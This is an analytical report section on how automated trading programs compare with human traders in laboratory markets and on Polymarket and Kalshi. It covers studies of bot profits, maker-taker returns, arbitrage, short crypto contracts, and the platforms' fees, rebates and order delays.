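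The AA programs in the Bristol sessions had two handicaps, and De Luca measured the effect of each in *Why Robots Failed* (2015).

The first handicap was that the programs traded too soon. They accepted the best available price whenever the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell was no more than 15% of the average of the two. If these offers are 186 and 214, the gap is 28, or 14% of 200, so a program that is buying pays 214 at once instead of waiting for a price nearer 200. AA's inventor had intended a threshold of 1%. The second handicap was that each program could work on only one order at a time, while people could have several in the market at once.

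De Luca ran 24 ten-minute markets with economics students in Madrid, covering all four combinations. The times below are medians for orders that a trader could fill at a profit at the equilibrium price. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' profits as a percentage of their average.

| Orders a program handles | Gap it accepts | Programs' time to fill | People's time to fill | Who earned more |
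|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 0.3 seconds | 20 seconds | People, by 18.4% |
| One | 1% | 1.7 seconds | 12 seconds | Programs, by 3.4% |
| Several | 15% | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | No clear difference |
| Several | 1% | 0.8 seconds | 20 seconds | Programs, by 3.6% |

Speed alone did not guarantee a win. The programs were at least seven times as fast as the people in every combination, but they lost badly in one. Some of their speed in that combination came from overpaying, because a buyer who accepts any price trades quickly.

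The ability to handle several orders at once is closer to what this report calls attention. With it, the impatient programs went from doing much worse than people to doing about as well. The patient programs' lead over people hardly changed, but the efficiency of the whole market rose from 78.0% to 81.8%. People must therefore have gained too, so a program's ability to handle more orders does not always leave them worse off.

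De Luca seems to have tested each combination on a single group of six students, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The evidence for the 3.4% lead is also weak by the usual statistical standards. Still, the findings change how to read *Too Fast Too Furious*, whose programs almost certainly had both handicaps because its sessions took place before De Luca corrected the software. Its comparison between fast and slow programs still stands, but the near-tie between people and slow programs might not hold with a better program.

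### Telling people that a program is present

Grossklags and Schmidt used a program that did not need to estimate the value of what it traded. Six people at a time bought and sold contracts in five imaginary firms, and a bank would always buy or sell a bundle of one contract in each firm for 100. If the five contracts were on offer for a total of 97, the program bought them all and sold the bundle to the bank, for a certain profit of 3. If traders were willing to pay a total of more than 100 for the five contracts, it bought a bundle from the bank and sold them the contracts individually.

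Anyone could have done the same calculations, but the program did them continuously and acted on them immediately. This advantage was almost purely structural, and it earned the program only about 0.3% on its money in 75 minutes. The people's corresponding loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

The program had a larger effect on prices. In 18 sessions with 108 people, Grossklags and Schmidt compared markets without a program, markets with a program that nobody mentioned, and markets where everyone knew about it. Their measure of accuracy is 1 when the price of a contract equals its true value. It averaged 0.82 without a program, 0.75 with a hidden one and 0.81 with a disclosed one. The program was just as fast and attentive when hidden as when disclosed, so neither quality can explain the difference between those two results. Grossklags and Schmidt had wondered whether people would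 stop trading once they knew about the program, but found no sign of this.

Disclosure is therefore easy and may keep prices accurate. It did not noticeably change who made money, and the experiment tested only one harmless program in a small market. On an exchange where everybody already assumes that most orders come from programs, traders would learn nothing new from an announcement.

### A simulation of batch auctions

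None of these experiments changed the trading rule. Chen and colleagues did, but in a simulated prediction market where ten simple programs, the "slow traders", stood in for people. Each slow trader held private hints about some of the contracts, ignored public evidence and traded in only 30% of the time steps. The other 20 agents were faster and used the public evidence, which half of them interpreted well and half badly.

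The agents acted before the slow traders in every step under continuous trading, whereas batch clearing processed all the orders in a step together. Across 40 simulated worlds, the slow traders lost an average of 3.4 under continuous trading and gained an average of 9.2 under batch clearing, in the simulation's own money. Batch clearing also brought prices closer to what all the evidence implied. When Chen and colleagues removed the slow traders, the two rules gave the same results.

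This result agrees with the theory of batch auctions, but it is partly built into the simulation. Chen and colleagues assumed that agents would always act first under continuous trading, and they note that the benefit depends on this assumption.

They also ran six worlds in which two Claude language models read invented news reports and gave a probability for each contract each day. Batch clearing again improved their overall measure of the market, which rewards accurate prices and penalises contracts settled wrongly. But it no longer helped the slow traders, whose average profit fell by 0.83 (margin of error 0.63). The Claude models gave more moderate forecasts than the simple agents, so they did not trade as far ahead of the slow traders, and batch clearing had less to protect them from. Six worlds are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to test protective rules with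 the kind of program that will use the market.

In the simulated market, the rule for paying a monitor to find evidence affected how much good judgement was worth. When the market paid only for new evidence, the owners of agents that used Sonnet, the stronger model, earned 12.5 more per world than the owners of agents that used Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the difference was 2.9 and could have been chance.

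### Markets tuned to balance people and programs

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) put real people in a market with programs and tried to give the two groups balanced influence. In April 2023 they ran markets on 30 published findings in the social sciences. Traders bet on whether each finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study, and each market stayed open for 12 hours. The 97 human traders were academics from the relevant fields. The programs were trained on 402 earlier replications and used 41 measurements of each paper, such as its statistics and facts about its authors.

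Each program received $500 and each person $25 per market. With these sums fixed, Chakravorti and colleagues adjusted two settings to balance the groups' influence: liquidity, which determines how far a single purchase moves the price, and the number of programs that could trade in any second. Without restrictions, the programs would have settled on a price within a short run of trades, so the researchers limited their trading to let people influence the price all day. Nobody could trade more than one share at a time, which stopped the programs from using their larger budgets all at once. The programs traded first in each second, but this is unlikely to have mattered much over 12 hours.

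These settings removed much of the programs' advantage in speed and some of their advantage in attention. The researchers could choose them because they owned the programs. The operator of an open market can't reprogram other people's software to trade less often. It could limit how often each account trades, but that would give program owners a reason to open more accounts.

Adding people widened the range of final prices, from 61 to 76 cents in markets with programs alone to between 35 and 90 cents in the mixed markets, but it did not make the forecasts much better. The markets with programs alone predicted success for all 30 findings and were right about 17, while the mixed markets were right about 16. The average distance between the final price and the outcome was about 45 cents in the mixed markets and 47 with programs alone, compared with 50 for a price fixed at 50 cents.

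Three of the six fields also had markets with people alone. These were by far the most accurate markets in psychology, the least accurate in sociology and about as accurate as the mixed markets in economics. For one psychology finding that failed to replicate, the price was 17 cents with people alone, 71 with programs alone and 57 in the mixed market, so mixing the two gave a worse forecast than people made alone. The mixed markets also did not ensure that people made money, since only 30% to 50% of the participants at each event made a profit.

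Balanced influence improves a forecast only if each group has information the other lacks. In 2023 the academics could read the whole paper but the programs could not. Language models can now read it too, so the same settings might produce quite different results.

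## Polymarket and Kalshi: who makes money and why

Each contract in a prediction market has a known value once the event is decided, so researchers can calculate what every trade earned without having to assign values as they do in laboratory experiments. They also have far more trades to study. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest platforms, had a combined trading volume of nearly $24 billion in April 2026.

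### How the platforms match traders

Both platforms run a continuous order book in which customers trade with one another. Every contract has a Yes side and a No side, and exactly one of them pays out. This allows the platform to match two buyers with each other, which stock exchanges do not do. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes this kind of match on Polymarket. If one person bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the platform can fill both orders by taking $1 from the pair and creating one Yes share and one No share.

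Polymarket matches orders on its own computers but records the resulting trades on Polygon, a public blockchain, along with the wallet on each side. Anyone can look up what a wallet bought, when, at what price and how the bet turned out. Kalshi, which operates under the US futures regulator, also publishes its trades and whether the taker bought Yes or No, but not who traded. Outsiders can compare Kalshi's makers with its takers, but they can't follow an account over time unless the company gives them the data.

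*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that Polymarket's live public feed and the blockchain agreed on whether the taker was buying or selling only about 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. A study of makers and takers therefore has to use the blockchain record.

### Picking winners and getting good prices

Joshua Della Vedova, of the University of San Diego's business school, analysed 222 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and February 2026. Della Vedova sorted the accounts into five types, which LeCompte lists in *Prediction Versus Execution*.

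| Type | Definition | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | More than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total | 73,935 |
| Sophisticated | More than $10,000 traded, across several markets and over 30 days of activity | 64,913 |
| Active retail | 10 to 1,000 trades | 1,305,716 |
| Casual | 2 to 9 trades | 421,983 |
| One-shot | One trade | 114,861 |

According to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, bots were the only type of trader to make a profit. They earned $133 million although they picked the winning side 49.9% of the time, while retail traders lost money despite picking it 51.3% of the time.

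This is possible because a trader's profit depends on the price as well as the result. A contract that costs *p* and wins with probability *q* earns *q* − *p* on average, so a trader who is right exactly as often as the price implies breaks even.

| Price paid | How often the trader is right | Average result per contract |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 | 80% | 5 cents lost |
| $0.85 | 90% | 5 cents gained |
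| $0.48 | 50% | 2 cents gained |
| $0.10 | 12% | 2 cents gained |

Whether a trader makes money depends on the prices they pay as well as how often they are right. Someone who buys favourites at 85 cents loses money if only 80% of them win, but a 12% win rate can be enough to make a profit on outsiders bought at 10 cents.

Della Vedova uses "forecasting" to mean picking the right side and "execution" to mean getting a good price. Among human traders the two were almost unrelated, sharing less than 1% of their variance. Those who often picked winners tended to buy late, after the price had moved most of the way towards the result.

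On average, the bots entered a position more than eight days before the contract paid out, compared with about three days for casual retail traders. Quantpedia reports that roughly 70% of the bots' advantage came from entering earlier, and the rest from earning the spread and placing orders better.

To buy a contract five days before others do, a trader has to notice early that the price is good, and Polymarket has a great many contracts to check. The trader doesn't need a fast cable, unlike in the races on the London Stock Exchange, which last a few millionths of a second. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, used Della Vedova's definition of a bot and found that the typical bot made 89 trades on each day it was active, across a wide range of markets, compared with 2.2 for other accounts.

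Few of these opportunities are worth a person's time. Pew puts the average trade of a typical user at $6.50. That buys 13 or 14 contracts at 48 cents each, and a gain of two cents per contract comes to about 27 cents. A program that finds 89 such trades a day makes about $24, but a person could earn more at almost any job.

The five-day gap probably overstates the role of attention, because it may partly reflect what people like to bet on. Someone betting on tonight's basketball game cannot buy eight days early if the market opened yesterday. Buying early also ties up money until the event, which favours traders with capital to spare.

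The bots could have had better judgement than a coin toss even though they were right only 49.9% of the time. Buying early earns nothing if early prices are right, since a 50-cent contract that wins half the time only breaks even. The bots must therefore have bought contracts for less than they were worth, which a program can do in two ways. It can leave a bid at 48 cents until someone in a hurry sells it a contract that everybody values at 50. Or it can work out that a contract priced at 48 cents is worth 50 before the rest of the market does. Only the second requires special judgement about the event, but the program is right half the time either way.

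Della Vedova's abstract gives some support to the patient bid, because no type of trader picked winners more often than prices implied. But execution has to be measured against a fair price, and the conventional choice, the volume-weighted average price, gave misleading results. Della Vedova also checked 14.1 million option contracts from the Chicago exchange CBOE. Forecasting and execution were separate skills there too, but the more accurate traders made more money. Option traders choose a target price and an expiry date as well as a direction, so the odd result that people are right more often and end up poorer may be peculiar to simple Yes or No bets.

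### Why makers do better than takers

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. It compared types of orders rather than bots with people, and found that successful traders mostly posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted other traders' prices with market orders. Among accounts that made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits.

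An earlier version of their paper, with data up to October 2025, estimated that an account that only posted orders was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one that only accepted existing ones (reported in Edelstein, 2026, *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*). The median user had never posted an order.

Takers pay extra to trade immediately, and they lose the largest share of their stake on long shots. Paying 51 cents for a contract worth 50 loses 2% of the stake on average, while paying 6 cents for a contract worth 5 loses 17%. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* shows that spreads on Polymarket are also wider for long shots. Akey and colleagues found that the bottom 95% of users made 56% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000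 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

Anyone can post a limit order, but programs are better placed than people to gain this advantage because a waiting order needs watching. News can make the order's price out of date at any hour. A program can cancel it at 3 a.m., when a human trader is asleep, and then post new orders in a hundred other markets.

Traders can lose a lot of money by posting orders badly. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports, citing Akey's co-authors, that the traders who lose the most act as market makers, as do those who win the most.

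One study of Kalshi trades, which The American Prospect describes, found that takers lost an average of 1.12% on every trade and makers gained as much. In Kalshi's early days, before institutional market makers arrived, takers gained and makers lost. The order book already distinguished makers from takers then, so this distinction alone did not make posting orders profitable. Posting orders seems to have become profitable because professional firms brought software that could keep quotes up to date.

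*Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, puts takers' losses on Kalshi at about $584 million between July 2021 and mid-May 2026. The title goes further than the data, because the takers may include trading firms and some individuals may be makers. Ordinary users probably still lost most of the money, given how few of them post orders on Polymarket.

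Part of this loss comes from people's own judgement. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. If a contract that wins 8% of the time sells for 10 cents, a maker who sells it gains two cents on average and doesn't need to be quick. The buyer would still overpay if a batch auction replaced the continuous book.

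### Profit without a forecast

Some trades don't require predicting what will happen. In the laboratory, Grossklags and Schmidt's program made a guaranteed profit by buying a complete set of contracts for less than the set would pay. Saguillo and colleagues looked for the same opportunity in Polymarket's records. It arises, for example, when the contracts on a home win, a draw and an away win in a football match together cost less than $1.

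Saguillo and colleagues also looked for pairs of logically connected markets. If "Team A wins by at least two goals" is true, then "Team A wins" must also be true, so the first contract should never cost more than the second. Such pairs are hard to find because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of contracts. The researchers narrowed the search by date and topic, then had a language model read the contract descriptions for dependencies.

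They estimate that traders made about $40 million from both kinds of arbitrage, in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. This is the closest Polymarket comes to a purely structural gain, because earning it took only arithmetic, speed and the patience to check thousands of prices. The arbitrage carries a little risk, since traders buy the contracts one at a time and the price of the last may rise before they complete the set. It also benefits the market by making prices consistent. The $40 million may overlap with Della Vedova's $133 million, so the two should not be added.

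### Most busy accounts lose money

Trading like a machine is not enough to make money. In Bloomberg's analysis of about two million wallets active since the start of 2025, Silverman and colleagues found that the bots gained $131 million as a group. That is close to Della Vedova's figure, as expected, since both use the same definition and overlapping data. But most of the bots lost money, and the group's profit came mostly from 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each.

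Pew found the same in a newer sample. It followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026, and 11% of them made at least 1,000 trades. Della Vedova's rule would classify nearly all of these busy accounts as bots. The typical busy account lost around $140, while 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much. Pew chose its accounts from the latest trades in ten popular markets, so its sample provides little evidence about the obscure markets where a program's ability to wait might help it most.

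*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymous account data that Kalshi supplied for its 2024 election markets. The returns below are each group's profits after fees in the month before the election, as a share of the total dollars it traded in that month.

| Trades per account | Share of accounts | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
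| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

A few hundred accounts did nearly four-fifths of the trading and were the only group to gain. Yet only about 30% of accounts with more than 100 trades made a profit, compared with about half of accounts with two to ten trades.

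The table also depends heavily on one election result. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the busiest accounts put 64% of theirs on Donald Trump. Had Harris won, the one-time traders would have done well. The result mattered less to the busiest accounts than the 64% suggests, because most of their volume came from traders who bought both sides of the same contract at different times, as a market maker does.

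A program lets its owner trade thousands of times, but this also multiplies the losses from a bad strategy. Only a few owners of trading software have programs good enough to benefit from the structural advantage.

### Telling a bot from a person

None of these studies observed a program directly. Della Vedova and Bloomberg inferred automation from the number of trades, but a keen human could pass a threshold of 1,000 trades over more than three years by making less than one a day. A script that buys one contract a week would count as retail. The rule also partly determines the result. Market makers trade constantly, so a category of frequent traders will contain most of them, whether people or programs run them.

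Many traders combine their own judgment with software. Futurism quotes Michael Boss, a former professional poker player who places 60 trades a minute on Kalshi and considers sports the easiest money. Boss presumably chose the sports and the strategy, but software must place most of the trades.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. If someone bets on Yes from one wallet and No from another, the records show a winner and a loser, even though the trader broke even. Large operators probably use several wallets, so profits may be even more unequal than they look.

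Some customers wash trade, which means they trade with themselves to look active, in the hope that Polymarket will reward activity with cryptocurrency. Silverman and colleagues argue that this hardly affects figures on profit, because these customers don't hold positions for long. But it does affect who counts as a bot, since anyone who trades with themselves 1,001 times will pass the threshold. That may be one reason why so many "bots" lose small amounts. *Polymarket Users* (Grégoire, 2026), the public dataset behind the study by Akey and colleagues, flags accounts as suspicious if they keep trading with the same few partners, but leaves them in the basic profit figures.

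These difficulties affect the split between people and programs much more than the split between makers and takers, which the blockchain records directly. The claim that makers do better than takers is therefore better supported than the claim that bots beat humans by $133 million.

### Luck and skill

The inequality of profits is weaker evidence than it looks. Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, argues that profits are generally unequal in betting and in retail derivatives trading. In 2015, for instance, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. Even a game of pure chance would produce a few big winners if some people staked a thousand times as much as others.

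A better test is whether the same accounts keep winning. Akey and colleagues found modest persistence from month to month but warn that sample selection may explain it. For example, if unlucky traders quit and lucky ones continue, the remaining accounts will look more skilful than they are.

A team that includes Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025, comparing the direction of each account's trades with random choices. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the team classified 3.1% of accounts as skilled and 0.1% as market makers, and that 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again when tested on new data. If the label reflected only luck, about 3% would be expected to qualify again. But more than half of the skilled accounts failed the second test, so a good record does not reliably show that an individual account is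 skilled.

*Beyond Profit Rankings*, a 2026 study, tested this more practically by copying profitable wallets in simulation and with live trades. It found that past profit did not reliably lead to further profit, for the wallets or for anyone copying them. Copying can fail even when the original trader is skilful, because the copier always buys later and often pays more.

Some traders profit from inside information. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes an account that made a profit of about $485,000 by betting $38,500 on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The account placed its largest trades hours before the operation was announced. But Akey and colleagues examined the biggest winners and concluded that inside information was unlikely to explain their results.

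### Whose knowledge the price contains

Gomez-Cram argues in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that a small minority of traders, rather than the crowd, makes prices accurate. About 3% of accounts earn steady profits, and their trades do most to move prices towards the right answer. The majority trade more in total but don't make prices more accurate, and their losses fund the minority's profits.

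The minority's judgement seems reasonably independent of its politics. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi traders' bets with the votes of their home areas. Among people who made up to ten trades, those from Republican areas bet more on Republicans. When bets were weighted by money, this connection disappeared among accounts with more than 100 trades, which did 93% of the trading. Kalshi's price was also closer to the result than the main poll-based forecasts. In the national race, its average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better) was 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for the poll-based models. But that race had only one outcome, so any forecast that gave Trump a better chance scored better. Across nineteen Senate races, Kalshi did only slightly better than the best poll-based model, scoring 0.090 against 0.094.

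PredictIt, an older exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract, which stops a few rich accounts from dominating the price. It scored 0.219 in the same race, worse than every market without such a limit. This suggests that giving traders more equal influence over a price can make it less accurate, but the evidence comes from one election, and PredictIt's high fees could also explain the score.

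Human knowledge can reach the price even when a program posts every quote. Suppose a campaign worker knows that a candidate is about to withdraw and buys No at 30 cents. The market maker's program has no information about the campaign, but it raises its offer to 32 cents, then 35, in response to the purchases. Bartlett found signs of this on Kalshi, where trades moved prices more in markets about a single person or company, where somebody is likely to have inside information, than in broader markets. Polls, injury reports and weather forecasts also come from people, or at least from institutions that people run.

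The programs depend on these people for income as well as information. In the election month, Kalshi's markets on 24 seats in the House of Representatives attracted only $236,000 in total. The polling site FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate than the market on these races, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better). The sample covers only six days, but with so little money in the market, a skilled trader, human or machine, had hardly any reason to study 24 local races.

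## Five-minute contracts, trading fees and delays on prediction markets

On Polymarket, people can bet on whether Bitcoin's price will be higher or lower in five minutes. The platform offers nearly the same bet over 15 minutes, an hour, four hours, a day or a week. Because the asset and the trading system are the same, comparing these contracts isolates the effect of their length better than comparing different platforms would.

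Polymarket launched the 15-minute and hourly contracts in September 2025 and the five-minute ones in February 2026. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, an analysis for the blockchain data company Dune, found that short crypto contracts made up 20–25% of the platform's volume by early 2026. In October Polymarket extended the format to gold (Roberts, 2026, *Polymarket launches 15-minute 'Up or Down' contracts for the price of gold*).

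### Contract length and automation

Armani classified the accounts that took existing offers between 15 February and 15 March 2026 and calculated each type's share of the volume traded.

| Contract length | Contracts per day on one asset | Share of automated accounts | Share of casual and regular traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 | 55% | 4–5% |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 62% | 4–5% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 45% | 26% (casual only) |
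| 4 hours or longer | 6 or fewer | 31% | 41% |

Short contracts divide one question into many small decisions. Someone who spent a minute on each five-minute Bitcoin contract would need almost five hours to cover one day's contracts. Each decision also involves little money. Automated accounts averaged $6–7 per trade in the two shortest contracts, compared with $35 in those of four hours or longer. In the five-minute contracts, 6,189 automated accounts made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while the 43,898 casual accounts made 166,000, or fewer than four each.

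Traders also need more speed in short contracts. Near the end of a five-minute contract, a small move in Bitcoin can turn a likely winner into a likely loser. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that traders who watch prices on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, could in theory see such moves before they reach Polymarket. They can then trade against out-of-date offers, as high-frequency traders do on stock exchanges.

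Automation's share was lower in five-minute contracts than in 15-minute ones, so it does not always rise as contracts get shorter. Armani thinks this is because bot owners had had more time to refine their 15-minute strategies. That seems plausible, because Polymarket launched the five-minute contracts only three days before the measurements began.

A more serious weakness of the classification is that it can count people who trade by hand as bots. Armani counts an account as a heavy bot if it made at least 10,000 trades, on at least 20 days and in at least 20 different hours of the day. An account counts as an active bot with only 1,000 trades over at least 10 days. A person who bet by hand on every five-minute contract for three hours a day would meet the lower threshold within a month. The same person betting once on every daily contract would make about 30 trades in that time. Automated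 accounts would therefore seem to have a larger share of the shorter contracts even if nobody used software.

Some people bet on whether Bitcoin will go up or down through apps that place the order with one tap. Armani says their trades look the same as a program's. Still, the average automated account in the five-minute contracts made 300 trades a day for a month, which few people could do. The direction of the result is probably right, but the exact percentages are unreliable. They also leave out makers, whose orders are often automated, and don't show who made money.

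People choose these contracts freely. One trader told Bloomberg the speed was "addictive". Annanay Kapila, a former quantitative trader who runs a derivatives exchange, said these markets are profitable for professionals because so many ordinary people want to bet on them.

### Moving the price in the last few seconds

Until August 2026, the result of each contract depended on the price of Bitcoin at a single moment. A trader with enough money could therefore bet on "up" and then push the price up by buying Bitcoin just before the contract ended.

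David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu looked for this pattern in 16,000 five-minute contracts and identified 821 wallets that fitted it, about one in 300 of those that traded the contracts (reported in Castro 2026, *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds*). These wallets may have gained $8.2 million in total, about $10,000 each on average, mostly from retail traders. The strategy requires good timing and a lot of capital, but no skill at forecasting Bitcoin's price.

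The suspicious trading largely disappeared when the contract lasted 15 minutes instead of five, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). One likely reason is that Bitcoin has usually moved further from its starting price after 15 minutes than after five, so a small push to the price is less likely to change the result.

Polymarket kept the five-minute contracts, but since 14 August it has settled them using an average price over 60 seconds (Polymarket, *Predictions Changelog*, 2026). If someone pushes Bitcoin up by $30 for two seconds, the average rises by only $1. This protects people who bet by hand as much as it protects programs, and they don't have to do anything.

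### Fees and rebates

In January 2026, Polymarket began charging takers a fee on 15-minute crypto contracts and passing some of the money to makers. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, explains that the fee was meant to stop programs from profiting from delays in Polymarket's prices. These programs mostly traded near even odds, where the fee was highest.

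Reports disagree about the size of this fee. The January version of Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* lists a fee of $0.78 for buying 100 contracts at 50 cents each, so the published maximum of 1.56% is a percentage of the $50 spent. The same fee is 0.78% of the $100 that the contracts pay if they win.

Chepkova instead gives a figure of about 3.15% for a 50-cent contract. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of Polymarket's documentation. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* quotes a fee of $1.56 for the same 100 contracts, or about 3.1% of the money spent. The fee in the later table is half that.

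A fee of 0.78 cents per contract makes the smallest latency arbitrage trades unprofitable. A program no longer has a reason to buy a contract at 50 cents if it is really worth 50.5, but it still gains 1.22 cents if the contract is worth 52. A person who buys a contract for exactly what it is worth used to break even on average, but now loses 0.78 cents. Every taker pays the fee, including people who never tried to exploit a delay.

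Polymarket paid makers, the traders who post orders that others accept, all of the fees for the first three days and 20% in the following week. Anyone could earn this rebate, but Bloomberg observed that in practice it rewards traders who can keep orders live around the clock, and that these traders overwhelmingly use automated systems. Other traders may benefit indirectly if the rebates lead makers to offer better prices.

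Polymarket has since changed the fee several times and extended it to most other subjects. The summer figure below comes from Polymarket's *Fees*, and the November figures come from its current fee table.

| Period | Contracts | Fee on $50 at even odds | Percentage of money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15-minute crypto | $0.78 | 1.56% |
| Summer 2026 | All crypto | $1.75 | 3.5% |
| Since late November 2026 | Bitcoin, 5 and 15 minutes | $1.25 | 2.5% |
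| Since late November 2026 | All other crypto | $0.25 | 0.5% |

Frequent takers now get part of their fees back. When Polymarket's *Taker Rebate Program* started in May, someone who made 35 crypto bets of $50 at even odds within 30 days qualified for a 3% rebate. The third level, Gold, paid 18% but required almost 3,500 such bets, or about 116 a day. In November Polymarket abolished the two levels below Gold and added a new top level that pays 60%.

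A taker at the top level now pays $0.50 on a $50 Bitcoin bet after the rebate, while an occasional bettor pays $1.25. To break even at even odds, the top-level taker has to be right 50.5% of the time and the occasional bettor 51.25%. The discounts work against the fee's original purpose, because programs that take stale offers thousands of times a month can qualify for the largest ones.

Polymarket's current rules for makers also tie rebates to volume, with standard rebates starting at $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days. A person who posts a few limit orders still pays no fee but no longer earns a rebate. None of these thresholds requires software, so a wealthy person could reach them by hand, but a program makes this much easier.

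### Delays for takers

Polymarket has also experimented with holding takers' orders for a fraction of a second. Makers can withdraw their offers in the meantime.

| From | Delay for takers in short crypto contracts |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 500 milliseconds (15-minute and hourly only) |
| Mid-February 2026 | None |
| 25 February 2026 | 250 milliseconds |
| 5 June 2026 | 250 milliseconds, and takers cannot cancel during the delay |
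| 17 August 2026 | 50 milliseconds |
| 4 September 2026 | 150 milliseconds |

Suppose Bitcoin jumps and a taker's program responds 20 milliseconds later. With a 250-millisecond delay, its order takes effect 270 milliseconds after the jump. A maker's program that cancels its offer within 60 milliseconds of the jump would be in time, but without the delay it could be up to 40 milliseconds too late. A person managing the same offer by hand would be too late in both cases.

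Polymarket removed the first delay without announcing it. In *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*, the news site Protos quotes one trader who called the half-second delay "basically free money" for makers, and another who said speed was now "the only moat". Removing the delay therefore moved profits from makers to the fastest takers, and both groups rely on programs.

Bloomberg reported that weekly volume in the 15-minute contracts then fell by 45%, from $260 million to $143 million. Armani attributes much of the fall to the new five-minute contracts, which attracted $258 million that week. Removing the delay may also have reduced volume, but the two changes happened so close together that the volume figures do not show how much each contributed.

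The June change took an advantage away from takers' programs. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that bots had been submitting and cancelling orders to test the market at little risk. A program could send an order, watch the price during the delay and cancel if the trade no longer looked good. Hardly anyone can do this by hand in a quarter of a second, so people trading by hand lost little when Polymarket banned these cancellations.

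In August Polymarket cut the delay to 50 milliseconds, then raised it to 150 less than three weeks later. It gave no reason for either change in its changelog, which lists no further changes to the delay up to mid-November. A longer delay favours makers over takers, but even half a second is too short for a person to notice the news, decide what it means and cancel an order. People can benefit from a longer delay only if the added protection leads makers to offer them better prices, and none of these reports measures whether that happened.

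### Limits on the number of orders

Polymarket limits how many orders a customer's software can send. In May 2025 it set the sustained limit at 3,000 orders every ten minutes, an average of five a second. It raised the limit to 80 a second in April 2026 and 200 a second in June, with similar limits for cancellations.

A person placing an order every five seconds would send 120 in ten minutes, so even the lowest limit never restricted anyone trading by hand, and only programs gained from the increase. A program that quotes one price in each of 1,000 markets needs 200 seconds to replace all its quotes at five orders a second, but only five seconds at 200 orders a second.

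Other traders may gain too, if makers who can update their quotes faster offer better prices. The higher limit also makes it practical to quote prices in markets that would otherwise have few offers. But it widens the gap between programs and people who make markets by hand, and it lets takers' programs pursue more out-of-date prices at once.

### Who is exempt from the delay

Crypto.com, a US-regulated exchange, used a much longer delay. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reported that the exchange held customers' sports bets for three seconds but did not delay market makers' bets. According to Sharecafe's *Crypto.com Imposes Betting Delay for Some Users*, the company said this "supports liquidity and fairness".

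A consultant quoted in MEXC's *Market makers exempt as Crypto.com slows retail wagers in live sports betting* (2025) linked the delay to people who bet from inside a stadium. They see a goal before it appears on other bettors' screens, which gives them a rare chance to act faster than a professional firm's software.

Suppose a goal raises the value of a contract from 40 cents to 70, and a spectator immediately sends an order to buy at 40. The market maker needs 1.5 seconds to learn of the goal and send a cancellation. With no delay, the spectator buys the contract at 40 cents. Delaying every message equally would not change this, as with speed bumps on stock exchanges. If only customers' orders are delayed, the cancellation takes effect first, after 1.5 seconds, and the spectator can't buy at 40 cents.

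There is a reasonable case for stopping spectators in stadiums, who profit from early news rather than better forecasts. Market makers who lose less to them can offer everyone else better prices. But the rule applied to every customer who was not a market maker, including someone watching at home who had correctly guessed what was about to happen.

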